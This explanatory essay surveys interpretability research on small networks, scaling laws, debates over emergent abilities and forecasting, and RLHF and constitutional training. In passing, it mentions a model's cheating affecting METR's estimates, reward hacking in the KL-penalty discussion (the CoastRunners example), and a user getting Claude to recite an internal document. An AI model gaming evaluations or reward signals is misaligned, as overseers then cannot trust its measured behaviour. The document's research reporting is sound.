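The most complete explanation of a trained network in these years was of a very small one. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, the answer for 100 and 50 is 37, because their sum, 150, is 37 more than 113. Clock arithmetic works the same way with 12: six hours after eight o'clock is two o'clock.

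The researchers trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered all of these correctly but did poorly on the rest, so it seemed to have memorised the answers. They kept training it, and after about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

By studying the weights, they found that the network was treating numbers as angles. On a clock face, each hour is 30 degrees, so 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. Together they make 420 degrees, a full turn plus 60, which is the position of 2. The network stores each angle as a cosine and a sine, and it can combine them according to two identities from school trigonometry:

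cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

sin(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = sin(*wa*) cos(*wb*) + cos(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Here *a* and *b* are the two numbers, and *w* is the angle between one number and the next (30 degrees on the clock). The network then scores each possible answer *c* by cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct.

If 113 numbers sit in order around a circle, neighbours are only about 3 degrees apart. The cosine of 3 degrees is more than 0.99, so a wrong answer next to the right one would score almost as well. The network avoids this by using five circles, on which the step from one number to the next is 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52 times as large, so neighbouring numbers are far apart. If all five circles counted equally, the right answer would score 5 and the number after it would score about −2.

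The researchers tested this explanation by changing the network. For 433 of the 512 neurons in the main layer, a formula based on just one of the five circles closely described the neuron's activity. Replacing these neurons' activity with the formula's values raised the loss by only 3 per cent and did not change accuracy. Removing any of the five frequencies (one for each circle) from the output made the network perform much worse, while keeping only those five reduced the loss by 70 per cent. When the researchers removed only the directions in the layer that carry the five frequencies, the loss rose to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 produced by giving every answer the same probability.

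Nanda and colleagues also used their explanation to trace how the network had changed during training. For the first 1,400 passes, it memorised. Over the next 8,000, it relied increasingly on the circles, although its loss on new pairs hardly changed. Then the memorised answers faded and the network suddenly did well on new pairs. The cause was probably weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, as it did in the family-tree network. Weight decay favours the circles because they need smaller weights than a memorised table does. The network did not grok without weight decay or something similar. When the researchers gave it enough data, it learned to handle new pairs without the delay.

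So the method had developed gradually, and only the network's performance changed suddenly. Although the researchers could explain the mechanism in detail, they had no general way to predict when such a jump in performance would happen.

Modular addition is more like noughts and crosses than Go, so this does not refute Lillicrap and Kording. The whole task can be described in a sentence, so it is less surprising that the network's method has a short description. The researchers still needed a great deal of manual work to find it.

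### The clock and the pizza

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) later found, in *The Clock and the Pizza*, that similar networks could add in what looked like a different way. They trained networks to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing the sum by 59. Some had ordinary attention, the mechanism by which a transformer combines information from different tokens, and others had attention that training could not adjust. The researchers concluded that the networks with ordinary attention used the Clock, their name for the method Nanda and colleagues had described, and that the others used a different method, which they called the Pizza.

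The Pizza method takes the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint between 8 and 6 lies in the direction of 7. Every pair that adds up to two o'clock has its midpoint somewhere on the line through 7 and 1, so the network only has to work out which line the midpoint is on. The method fails for opposite numbers, because their midpoint is the centre of the circle, which lies on every line. The score for an answer *c* is:

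|cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

The first factor falls to zero as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. Zhong and colleagues looked for this pattern in the outputs of one network, keeping one circle at a time. The Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation and the Clock formula about 75 per cent. The network made up for its weakness on nearly opposite pairs by using several circles. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with only one circle and 91.4 per cent with three. The designers' choice of attention had apparently changed how the network added, though they had specified neither method.

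Researchers now dispute this too. In *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025), Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues re-examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published. They studied all the neurons with the same frequency as a group, and found the same disc of midpoints in the supposed Clock network as in the Pizza network. They concluded that the Clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

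McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) argue in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that all these networks follow the same general strategy. Each frequency narrows the answer to a set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that appears in every set. Similarly, a number below 91 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and a remainder of 10 when divided by 13 must be 10.

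Researchers still accept the circles and their frequencies, but they disagree about how the neurons combine the two numbers, and the original tests fit more than one description of that step. Part of the disagreement is about how much detail matters, since McCracken and colleagues accept that networks can carry out the same strategy in different ways. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) says that nobody had yet fully explained how networks learn this task, and offers an explanation for two-layer networks.

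A large model may not use clock arithmetic even for questions that suit it. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes research on Meta's language model Llama-3.1-8B, which works out the month six months after August with the same decimal mechanism it uses for ordinary addition.

### A circuit for repetition

Researchers had also found a simple circuit in language models. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. One kind, the induction head, continues repeated sequences. If a story has mentioned "Mrs Quimby" and "Mrs" comes up again, the head makes "Quimby" more likely as the next word.

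This usually takes two heads in successive layers. The first adds to each token a record of the token before it, so "Quimby" carries a record of "Mrs". When "Mrs" appears again, the second head looks back for a token with a matching record, finds "Quimby" and copies it. The circuit works even for names that never appeared in the training data, so it is a method rather than a stored fact. It helps a model use what is in its prompt without any change to its weights, which is called in-context learning.

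Induction heads form during a short part of training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* shows that a bump appears in the loss curve at the same time. Because the loss is an average, most new abilities, including arithmetic, would hardly affect it. One-layer models, which have too few layers for the two-step circuit, do not have the bump. In small attention-only models, the researchers had causal evidence that the heads were responsible for in-context learning, but in larger models they had only correlations. Two years later, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) wrote in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* that people still knew relatively little about how these heads emerge.

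### Five features in two dimensions

Circuits like this one are the exception, because individual neurons in large language models seldom correspond to a single feature. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) built a small network to show how training can produce neurons that respond to several features. They relied on the idea that features are directions. Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found a well-known example in 2013, in networks that represent each word as a list of numbers. Subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gave a result close to the numbers for "queen", as if one direction stood for gender.

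In one of their experiments, Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five:

*h* = *Wx*

*x*′ = ReLU(*W*ᵀ*h* + *b*)

Here *x* is the list of five feature values, *h* is the compressed version and *x*′ is the network's reconstruction. The weights *W* give each feature an arrow in a plane, and *W*ᵀ uses the same arrows to read the features back. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* holds an adjustable constant for each feature.

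When the features were often active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. When they were rarely active, it stored all five as arrows pointing to the corners of a pentagon, 72 degrees apart.

If each arrow has length 1 and only the first feature is active, with a value of 1, the network computes 1 for that feature, cos 72° = 0.31 for each neighbour, and cos 144° = −0.81 for the two features farther away. ReLU turns the negative values into zeros, and a constant of −0.31 removes the neighbours' false values. The constant also lowers the first feature to 0.69, but slightly longer arrows can make up for that.

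The scheme fails if the first and third features are active together. Each then gets a reading of only 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the second feature, which lies between them, gets 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Adding the constant then leaves only the second feature, which was inactive. The network would do better to store fewer features if this happened often, but if it almost never happens, the three extra features are worth the occasional error.

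This arrangement makes the neurons polysemantic. If the first neuron measures the horizontal position, the five features contribute 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31 to it, so its activity has no single meaning. A layer with thousands of neurons has room for far more directions that are nearly at right angles and so interfere very little. The researchers had invented the features themselves, so they knew what to look for. They said it was very unclear how far the results applied to real networks.

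### Splitting neurons into features

If a language model stores features in this way, people who want to read it need to find the directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this on a small language model with a single layer of 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. They trained a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the activity of the layer as a sum of features:

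*x* ≈ *b* + *f*₁(*x*)*d*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*d*₂ + …

Here *x* is the activity of the 512 neurons, *b* is a constant, each *d* is the direction of a feature and each *f* is how active that feature is. The autoencoder calculates the activities of all the features from *x*:

*f*(*x*) = ReLU(*W*ₑ(*x* − *b*) + *b*ₑ)

Training sets the directions, the weights *W*ₑ and the constants by reducing:

squared error of the reconstruction + λ × (*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

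The second term penalises activity, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The pentagon shows why this helps. When only its second feature is active, the two neurons have values of 0.31 and 0.95. An autoencoder that used the neurons themselves as its directions would need a total activity of 1.26 to reproduce these values, while one that used the feature's own arrow would need only 1 and so incur a smaller penalty.

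The researchers trained autoencoders on 8 billion examples of the layer's activity and focused on one that produced 4,096 features. They argued that a typical feature was interpretable. They also studied several features in detail and confirmed that each responded to one kind of text and had a matching effect on the model's output. This success encouraged other researchers to train sparse autoencoders on much larger models.

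Bricken and colleagues had no equally good way to measure whether an autoencoder had found the right features. They chose the number of features themselves, and in other runs it ranged from 512 to 131,072. They also took no position on whether the model is really made of features or features are just a convenient description of it.

They had first tried to train models that would not need an autoencoder, by allowing only a few neurons to be active at a time. This removed superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic. They explained this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common situations that each lead to a different next token. If the neuron turns on for only one situation, the model predicts that token perfectly but has to guess among three tokens in the others, for an average loss of ¾ × ln 3 = 0.82. If it turns on for two, the model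 always has to guess between two tokens, for a loss of ln 2 = 0.69. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings, so lack of space is not the only reason neurons are hard to read.

### Using one model to explain another

Someone still has to work out what each neuron or feature means. In May 2023, Steven Bills and colleagues at OpenAI tried to automate this by using GPT-4, then the company's most capable model, to explain all 307,200 neurons of the older GPT-2 XL. For each neuron, they showed GPT-4 passages of text with the neuron's activity at each token and asked for a short explanation. They then gave GPT-4 only this explanation and asked it to predict the neuron's activity on other text. They scored each explanation by how well the predictions matched the real activity.

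Just over 1,000 neurons, about 0.3 per cent, had explanations that scored at least 0.8 out of 1. Most explanations scored poorly, as did those written by people. Polysemantic neurons were probably part of the problem, because a short phrase cannot cover several unrelated meanings. Even a perfect score would show only that the explanation predicts when a neuron is active, not how the network computes that activity or what later layers do with it.

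### Reading a network through its history

Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard University, thinks that most interpretability research starts too late, after training has finished. In a 2025 interview with Quanta Magazine, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she adapts the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's remark that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In her version, nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent, the version of gradient descent that developers use to train language models.

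Saphra gives the example of neurons that respond very strongly to one class of images, such as cats. When researchers prevented such neurons from forming during training, the network performed better. She suggests that they may be vestigial, left over from an early stage of training. A researcher who finds them in a finished network may nevertheless conclude that it needs them to recognise cats.

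Switching off a neuron in a trained network does not always reveal what the neuron does. If the model then gets worse at French, the neuron may be responsible for French, or it may interact so strongly with the rest of the network that removing it does damage for other reasons. Saphra finds it more convincing when a structure and an ability appear together during training. In one kind of language model, an internal structure formed, and immediately afterwards the model became much better at some difficult points of grammar. She also compares models that differ only in their random starting weights, to see whether those with a particular structure behave in a particular way. This research requires intermediate versions of models and repeated training runs, which companies rarely share.

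Like Lillicrap and Kording, Saphra wants researchers to study learning, but she does not think the recipe is enough, because small accidents early in a training run can have lasting effects. She goes too far when she tells Quanta Magazine that people who don't understand a model's origins "don't understand why anything works", because Nanda and colleagues could have worked out how their network adds from the finished weights alone. But they needed the earlier versions to discover that the circles had formed long before accuracy jumped. The finished weights also do not show why the network ended up with those five frequencies. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, the frequencies depend on the random numbers with which training began.

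## From 2020: Predictable error, less predictable abilities

Nanda and colleagues could explain how their small network added numbers, but they had no general way to predict when its accuracy would jump. Developers of large language models, by contrast, can forecast a model's average error quite closely before training it, though they cannot explain how its weights will achieve that error. They find it much harder to forecast what the model will be able to do.

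### Scaling laws

The forecasts rely on scaling laws, which are formulas that relate a model's loss to its size, its training data and the computation spent on training it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion weights. When neither data nor training time was the limit, the loss on new text closely followed this formula:

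*L* = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Here *L* is the loss and *N* is the number of weights, excluding those that encode the vocabulary and the positions of tokens. Under this power law, multiplying *N* by a given factor always lowers *L* by the same proportion, and each doubling lowers it by about 5 per cent. The formula gives a loss of 2.38 for a model with 1 billion weights and 1.99 for one with 10 billion, so the typical probability that the model assigns to the correct token rises from about 9 to 14 per cent. Halving the loss would take about 9,000 times as many weights.

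Similar formulas hold for data and computation. Ten times as much computation, divided in the best way between model size and data, lowers the loss by about 11 per cent. The network's layout matters much less. Kaplan and colleagues changed the ratio of its width to its depth by a factor of 40 with only a slight effect on the loss.

Kaplan and colleagues compared their formulas to the ideal gas law, which leaves out individual molecules. Artificial networks therefore have, at least for their average error, the kind of simple description that Lillicrap and Kording had questioned for brains. But physicists can derive the gas law from the motion of molecules, while Kaplan and colleagues could predict the error but admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws.

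The laws also have limits. The loss cannot fall to zero, because nobody can predict every next word, so later versions add a floor:

*L* = *L*∞ + (*N*₀ / *N*)^α

*L*∞ is the loss that remains however large the model becomes, and researchers fit the constants *N*₀ and α to their results. Because the slope differs between experiments, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length account of deep learning theory, treats such a law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem.

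A formula that fits well can still lead to bad advice. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra computation for larger models and only a little for more data. In 2022, Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that this advice greatly underestimated the data needed. Their model Chinchilla had a quarter as many weights as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and used similar computation, but it was trained on far more text and performed better.

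Kaplan and colleagues warned that a smooth fall in the loss might hide abrupt changes in what models can do. They pointed out that, similarly, one cannot tell from steady economic growth which inventions are behind it.

### Two forecasts of GPT models

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion weights, and its loss broadly continued the trend. Tom Brown and colleagues, who built it, put more emphasis on its ability to learn from its prompt. When they gave it a few sums with answers, followed by a sum without one, it supplied the answer. This is called in-context learning, and induction heads make a simpler form of it possible.

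GPT-3 got about 80 per cent of three-digit additions right. Versions with 6 billion and 13 billion weights got 1 and 8 per cent, according to figures that Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, take from a survey. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for the sums in their test and found fewer than 1 per cent of them, so the model had not simply memorised the answers. No one could have predicted from the scaling law for the loss alone that addition would improve so much between the two largest versions.

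OpenAI tried to forecast one of GPT-4's abilities as well as its loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how researchers accurately predicted the model's final loss on a collection of OpenAI's own code that was not in the training data. They made the prediction soon after training began, without using any results from the run, by extrapolating from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

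The ability was solving short programming problems from a test called HumanEval. The researchers used models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation and fitted a power law to the average logarithm of the pass rate (the share of attempts that solve a problem). A small model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts will usually look unable to solve it if it gets only one try. With enough attempts, researchers can tell when a slightly larger model succeeds twice as often.

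OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. It published the graph for one group of 23 problems, where the forecast was very close. It reported that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

This was a success, but the method required every small model to solve each problem at least once in many attempts. It could therefore predict improvement in abilities that small models already had slightly, but not the appearance of new ones. OpenAI also reported results on a task that involves judging whether a bet was wise given what the gambler knew, regardless of the outcome. Several earlier models had done worse on it as they grew larger, but GPT-4 reversed that trend and did very well.

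### Abilities that appeared with size

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. CSET points out that this definition doesn't mention suddenness or unpredictability, although the paper treats both as essential. In the typical graph, accuracy stays near chance while training computation increases tenfold several times, then rises well above chance.

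| Task | Model that first did clearly better than chance | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 13 billion |
| Adding and subtracting four- and five-digit numbers | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects | GPT-3 | 175 billion |
| Questions that invite common false answers | Gopher | 280 billion |
| Deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences | PaLM | 540 billion |

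When GPT-3 failed at the last task, Brown and colleagues suspected the architecture or the training objective, and suggested building a model that reads text in both directions. Google's PaLM kept the same general design as GPT-3. It also failed with 62 billion weights, but succeeded with 540 billion. So GPT-3's builders had misjudged what the ability required, even though they knew exactly how they had trained the model.

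Some methods of using or training models also helped only at large sizes. Asking a model to write out its steps before answering a mathematics problem began to help at roughly 100 billion weights. Tuning models to follow instructions harmed performance in those with 8 billion weights or fewer and improved it in those with about 100 billion.

The size at which an ability first appears depends partly on how well people know how to train models at the time. The version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance on 14 tasks where GPT-3 and Google's LaMDA did not, though both were more than twice as large. Wei and colleagues suggest that PaLM may have had better training data, including more code and more languages. Other researchers soon got instruction tuning to work in a model with 11 billion weights and a different architecture.

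### How scoring can create a jump

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University objected in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. If a model has the same, independent chance *p* of getting each digit of a sum's five-digit answer right, its chance of getting the whole answer right is *p*⁵.

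| Chance of getting each digit right | Average number of correct digits | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.5 | 3% |
| 0.8 | 4 | 33% |
| 0.95 | 4.75 | 77% |

Between the first two rows, the model gains 1.5 correct digits, and its share of fully correct answers rises by 30 percentage points. Between the last two, it gains 0.75 of a digit and 44 points. Progress therefore slows down when measured in digits but speeds up when measured in whole answers.

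When Schaeffer and colleagues scored GPT-3 models by how many digits in each answer needed correcting, arithmetic performance improved smoothly with model size. According to CSET, the researchers could also use this score to predict the sharp rise in completely correct answers. They also examined BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that more than 92 per cent of the apparently emergent abilities occurred under just two scoring rules, which give credit only for exactly matching the right answer or only for choosing the right option. They could also produce sudden jumps in the measured performance of image-recognition networks by choosing a harsh enough score.

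Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. On six tasks, they found that as small models grew, the loss on the correct answer fell before accuracy improved. They argued that a lack of partial credit could not fully explain the jumps, because jumps also occur on multiple-choice tests, which have no long answer to get partly right. This argument is incomplete, because a multiple-choice score also gives no credit when a model raises the probability of the right option from 10 to 20 per cent but still rates another option as more likely.

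Some readers have treated the objection as a refutation. CSET reports that the science committee of the US House of Representatives described emergent abilities as "debunked by rigorous statistical analysis". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a work on AI agents, gives both positions but captions the graphs with the statement that claimed emergent abilities "evaporate" when the metric changes.

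The improvement in whole answers is still real. A customer who needs the right total has little use for four correct digits out of five, and may reasonably care more about the harsh score than the smooth one. CSET also notes that Schaeffer and colleagues devised their smoother scores after other researchers had discovered the jumps. They showed that a suitable score could have predicted a jump, but forecasters have to find that score beforehand.

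### Thresholds and lucky runs

Some thresholds remain even with a smoother score. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. They plotted performance against pretraining loss instead of model size. Models with the same loss performed about equally well, whether they were small and trained on a lot of text or larger and trained on less.

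Performance on eight tasks improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematics problems in the two languages, models did no better than random guessing until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores rose gradually.

Du and colleagues checked the exam questions with two scores that give partial credit. The simpler one, the probability the model assigned to the right option, showed the same threshold. The other, the Brier score, adds up the squared errors in the probabilities of all the options, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 always scores:

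(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × (0 − 0.25)² = 0.75

This score did improve before the threshold, but only towards 0.75. That is not evidence of knowledge, because a model can improve to 0.75 without learning any answers. For example, a model that always gives option A a probability of 0.7 and each of the other three 0.1 has an average Brier score of 1.02 if the right answers are evenly spread. If it instead gives each option 0.25, its score improves to 0.75.

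Du and colleagues trained 28 of their models, with up to 6 billion weights, on no more than 500 billion tokens each. All 28 scored close to chance on the four difficult tasks, so a forecaster who had only their final results on these tasks would have had no clear upward trend to extrapolate.

Du and colleagues propose calling an ability emergent if models have it only when their loss is below some threshold. This makes some abilities easier to forecast, because the loss is predictable and performance past the threshold follows it closely. But they found their threshold of 2.2 by experiment, and it applies only to their text and their way of dividing it into tokens. Their results do not show which new tasks will have a threshold or where it will be.

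Chance can create apparent thresholds too. In *Distributional Scaling Laws for Emergent Capabilities* (2025), Rosie Zhao, Naomi Saphra and colleagues trained many copies of small models that differed only in their random seeds, the numbers that determine things such as the starting weights. On tasks with longer sequences than those in training, the copies tended to either succeed or fail, with few results in between. The chance of success rose gradually with model size.

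Suppose a successful run scores 90 per cent and a failed one 10 per cent, and the chance of success at four increasing sizes is 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent. A company that trains one model of each size might well see scores of 10, 10, 90 and 90, and conclude that the ability emerged at the third size. But the average scores over many runs would rise in equal steps, from 26 to 42, 58 and 74. Zhao and colleagues found that, on the same task, some random seeds produced a smooth trend and others a sudden jump.

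Unlike in Schaeffer's explanation, the jump here is a real difference between two models, but it isn't evidence that the larger size was necessary. Developers could estimate the chance of success by repeating the training, but they can rarely afford to with their largest models, so much of the published evidence comes from single runs. Zhao and colleagues found similar variation in the exam scores of larger language models, though their clearest evidence comes from small models.

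### What people mean by emergence

Researchers who agree about these results may still disagree about whether to call them emergence. CSET distinguishes two meanings of the word. In the first, an ability is emergent if nobody designed it into the model, and CSET argues that every ability of a neural network is emergent in this sense. In the second, an ability is emergent if it appears suddenly and unpredictably as models get larger. Schaeffer's objection applies only to the second meaning. Even if scoring turned out to explain every sudden jump, GPT-3's method of addition would still be one that no programmer wrote.

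CSET overstates the first point when it describes only the network's simple structure and training algorithm as designed. Developers also choose data to produce particular abilities, as the Olmo team did.

Leonardo Berti, Flavio Giorgi and Gjergji Kasneci ask in their survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), whether an ability should count as emergent if it looks sudden under a pass-or-fail score but gradual under a finer one. It can under Wei and colleagues' definition, because smaller models still fail the task. It does not count if the definition also requires the improvement to be unpredictable and someone has found a score that predicts it.

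Krakauer and colleagues, who study complex systems, call an ability emergent only if there is evidence that the inside of the system has reorganised in a way that permits a simpler description. They do not think suddenness or surprise is enough, and point out that a computer program may start working only when its programmer adds the last missing part, which nobody would call emergence. Engineers can predict how water flows from properties such as its density and pressure without following each molecule. An emergent ability in a language model should likewise involve internal variables that explain the model's behaviour without reference to every weight.

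Krakauer and colleagues discuss a possible example, a transformer trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found patterns in its activity that represented the state of the board, which the training data never showed directly. Krakauer and colleagues were not fully convinced. They saw only weak evidence that the network used this representation to choose its moves, and another study suggested that it relied on a large collection of rules of thumb.

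The network that learned to add on a circle meets their standard better. Nanda and colleagues could describe most of how it worked with five frequencies, and it applied the same method to sums that were not in its training data. Yet training had rewarded it for exactly this task, and Krakauer and colleagues say they would hardly call a property emergent if extensive training had programmed it. This condition is hard to apply without separating the ability from the mechanism, because the researchers wanted a network that could add but did not specify that it should use circles.

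The Czech philosopher Vladimír Havlík defends a much broader use of "emergent". In *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), he argues that the abilities of neural networks are emergent because they belong to the network as a whole and nobody can deduce them from the behaviour of single neurons. He calls the result "creation without understanding", though he admits the phrase is somewhat exaggerated. He considers the debate about scores irrelevant, because a different graph does not change whether a model has acquired an ability, and the steepness of a curve should not decide whether that ability is emergent.

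He also rejects Sheng Lu and colleagues' 2024 argument that supposedly emergent abilities result only from learning from examples in the prompt. In his view, a prompt is part of what the network processes, so an ability that depends on it still belongs to the network.

Havlík builds on Bedau's idea that some properties can be derived only by simulation. He argues that people can therefore discover what a neural network will learn only by training it. He cites a finding that changing one starting weight by about one ten-billionth can alter the result as much as choosing an entirely new set of starting weights.

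That sensitivity is a good reason to doubt that anyone will predict individual weights, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can predict abilities, because networks with very different weights may behave alike. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's score on part of a programming test from much smaller models. The forecast does not refute Havlík, because it was extrapolated rather than derived, but it shows that developers can sometimes learn what a network will do before training it. His definition also covers every ability a network has, so it cannot be used to identify which ones will be hard to forecast.

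### The record of forecasts

People have also tried to forecast abilities without knowing how future models will work. CSET describes forecasting contests organised by Jacob Steinhardt of the University of California, Berkeley. In 2021, forecasters greatly underestimated how well language models would perform on certain tests a year later. According to Steinhardt's review of the results, they expected a score of about 13 per cent on a set of difficult mathematics problems, and the best model scored about 50 per cent. The forecasts made in 2022 for 2023 were much more accurate.

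Broad trends have been fairly predictable since then. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines results from many tests into its Capabilities Index. Epoch's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, which uses data up to December 2025, reported that the best score was rising by about 15 points a year. GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025, so at that rate the best model in September 2026 would have scored about 166. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 167, according to Epoch's page on that model.

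But Epoch also found that progress sped up by about 90 per cent after April 2024. Extending the earlier rate from GPT-4's score of 126 in March 2023 would have given a score of only about 153 by September 2026. The trend was easy to extend after it changed, but people in early 2024 could not have used it to predict the change.

The Forecasting Research Institute compares the predictions of specialists with those of people with strong forecasting records. It concluded in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) that recent test results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress.

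Results on a single test can change much faster than the average. ARC-AGI-3 consists of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reported a best score of 0.5 per cent among leading models when the test was released in March 2026. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the foundation's standard software, and 99.9 per cent with software that used OpenAI's own methods for managing long tasks. To predict these results, a forecaster would have had to anticipate both the model and the software used with it. As CSET notes, people often find simple ways to improve a model's performance after training ends.

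Sometimes people cannot agree on the result even after a model has been tested. METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270, depending on how it counted cheating, so it was unclear which figure to judge a forecast against.

An index is easier to forecast partly because it averages many tests, so an unexpected gain on one may offset a disappointing result on another. The loss averages over far more, since it covers every token in a large body of text. Such averages help a company decide whether a larger model is worth its cost, but they are much less useful to people worried about one dangerous ability. CSET cites a RAND Corporation experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours devising plans for biological attacks, some with a language model's help and some without. To forecast when a model would make such plans substantially better, researchers would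 first need a score that rises gradually in weaker models, and CSET thinks that score would be hard to create. Researchers also cannot forecast an ability that nobody has thought to test.

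## From 2022: How far tuning produces the intended behaviour

Developers who can forecast a model's abilities still have to get it to do what they want. In 2022, OpenAI published a way of tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions, and developers still use versions of it.

### From example answers to rewards

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write and judge answers. They tuned GPT-3 in three steps and called the resulting models InstructGPT:

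1. **Examples.** Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the model learned to imitate them. This step used about 13,000 prompts.
2. **Comparisons.** For each of 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine answers from the model. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict which answers they would prefer.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** The model answered prompts from a set of 31,000, the reward model scored the answers, and training adjusted the weights to raise the scores.

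The reward model gives each answer a single number, *r*. For each pair of answers, its loss is:

−log σ(*r*(preferred answer) − *r*(other answer))

Here σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + *e*^−*z*), which turns the difference between the scores into a probability. If the preferred answer scores 2 and the other scores 1, the implied probability of that preference is 73 per cent and the loss is 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the probability is 27 per cent and the loss is 1.31. A ranking of nine answers provides 36 such pairs.

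In the third step, training maximises the average of:

*r*(*x*, *y*) − β log(π(*y* | *x*) / π₀(*y* | *x*))

Here *x* is the prompt, *y* is the answer, π is the probability the current model gives that answer, and π₀ is the probability the model gave it after the first step. The second term is a penalty for drifting from that earlier model. If training has made an answer ten times as likely, the logarithm is 2.3, and β sets how much this counts against the reward. Without the penalty, the model might learn odd answers that the reward model scores highly but people dislike, as the CoastRunners boat learned to circle a lagoon.

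The reward model correctly predicted 72 per cent of the choices made by the contractors it had learned from, and 70 per cent of those made by other contractors. It could hardly have done much better, because the contractors agreed with one another only about 73 per cent of the time.

Even so, the method worked well. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion weights, the contractors preferred InstructGPT 85 per cent of the time. On tasks such as summarising, where an answer should contain only what is in the source, InstructGPT models made up information 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. But tuning did not significantly reduce social bias, and it made the models worse at some standard tests, including translation from French. The researchers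 largely reversed these declines in performance by mixing pretraining text into the third step.

Ouyang and colleagues said that the method fitted the models to the preferences of a particular group, mostly the contractors and the researchers themselves, and did not claim to have captured human values. If helping a user conflicted with avoiding harm, the contractors put helpfulness first when they made the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. Anyone trying to learn what OpenAI intended would have had to infer it from tens of thousands of separate judgements.

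### Putting the intention in writing

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained an assistant to be harmless using a short list of principles, without human labels for harms. The model criticised and rewrote its own answers according to the principles, then learned to imitate the rewritten versions. Next, a model compared pairs of answers by the same principles, and these comparisons replaced human ones for harmlessness. Developers could then change the objective by editing a sentence in the list instead of collecting new human rankings.

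By January 2026, Anthropic had replaced the list with *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models and explains the reasons for them. Several Claude models are listed among the contributors. *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026) puts the text's length at more than 35,000 tokens and recounts how Richard Weiss had earlier got Claude Opus 4.5 to recite a document of this kind. That document was not in the instructions Anthropic gives the model at the start of a conversation, so the model must have learned it in training, which Anthropic confirmed.

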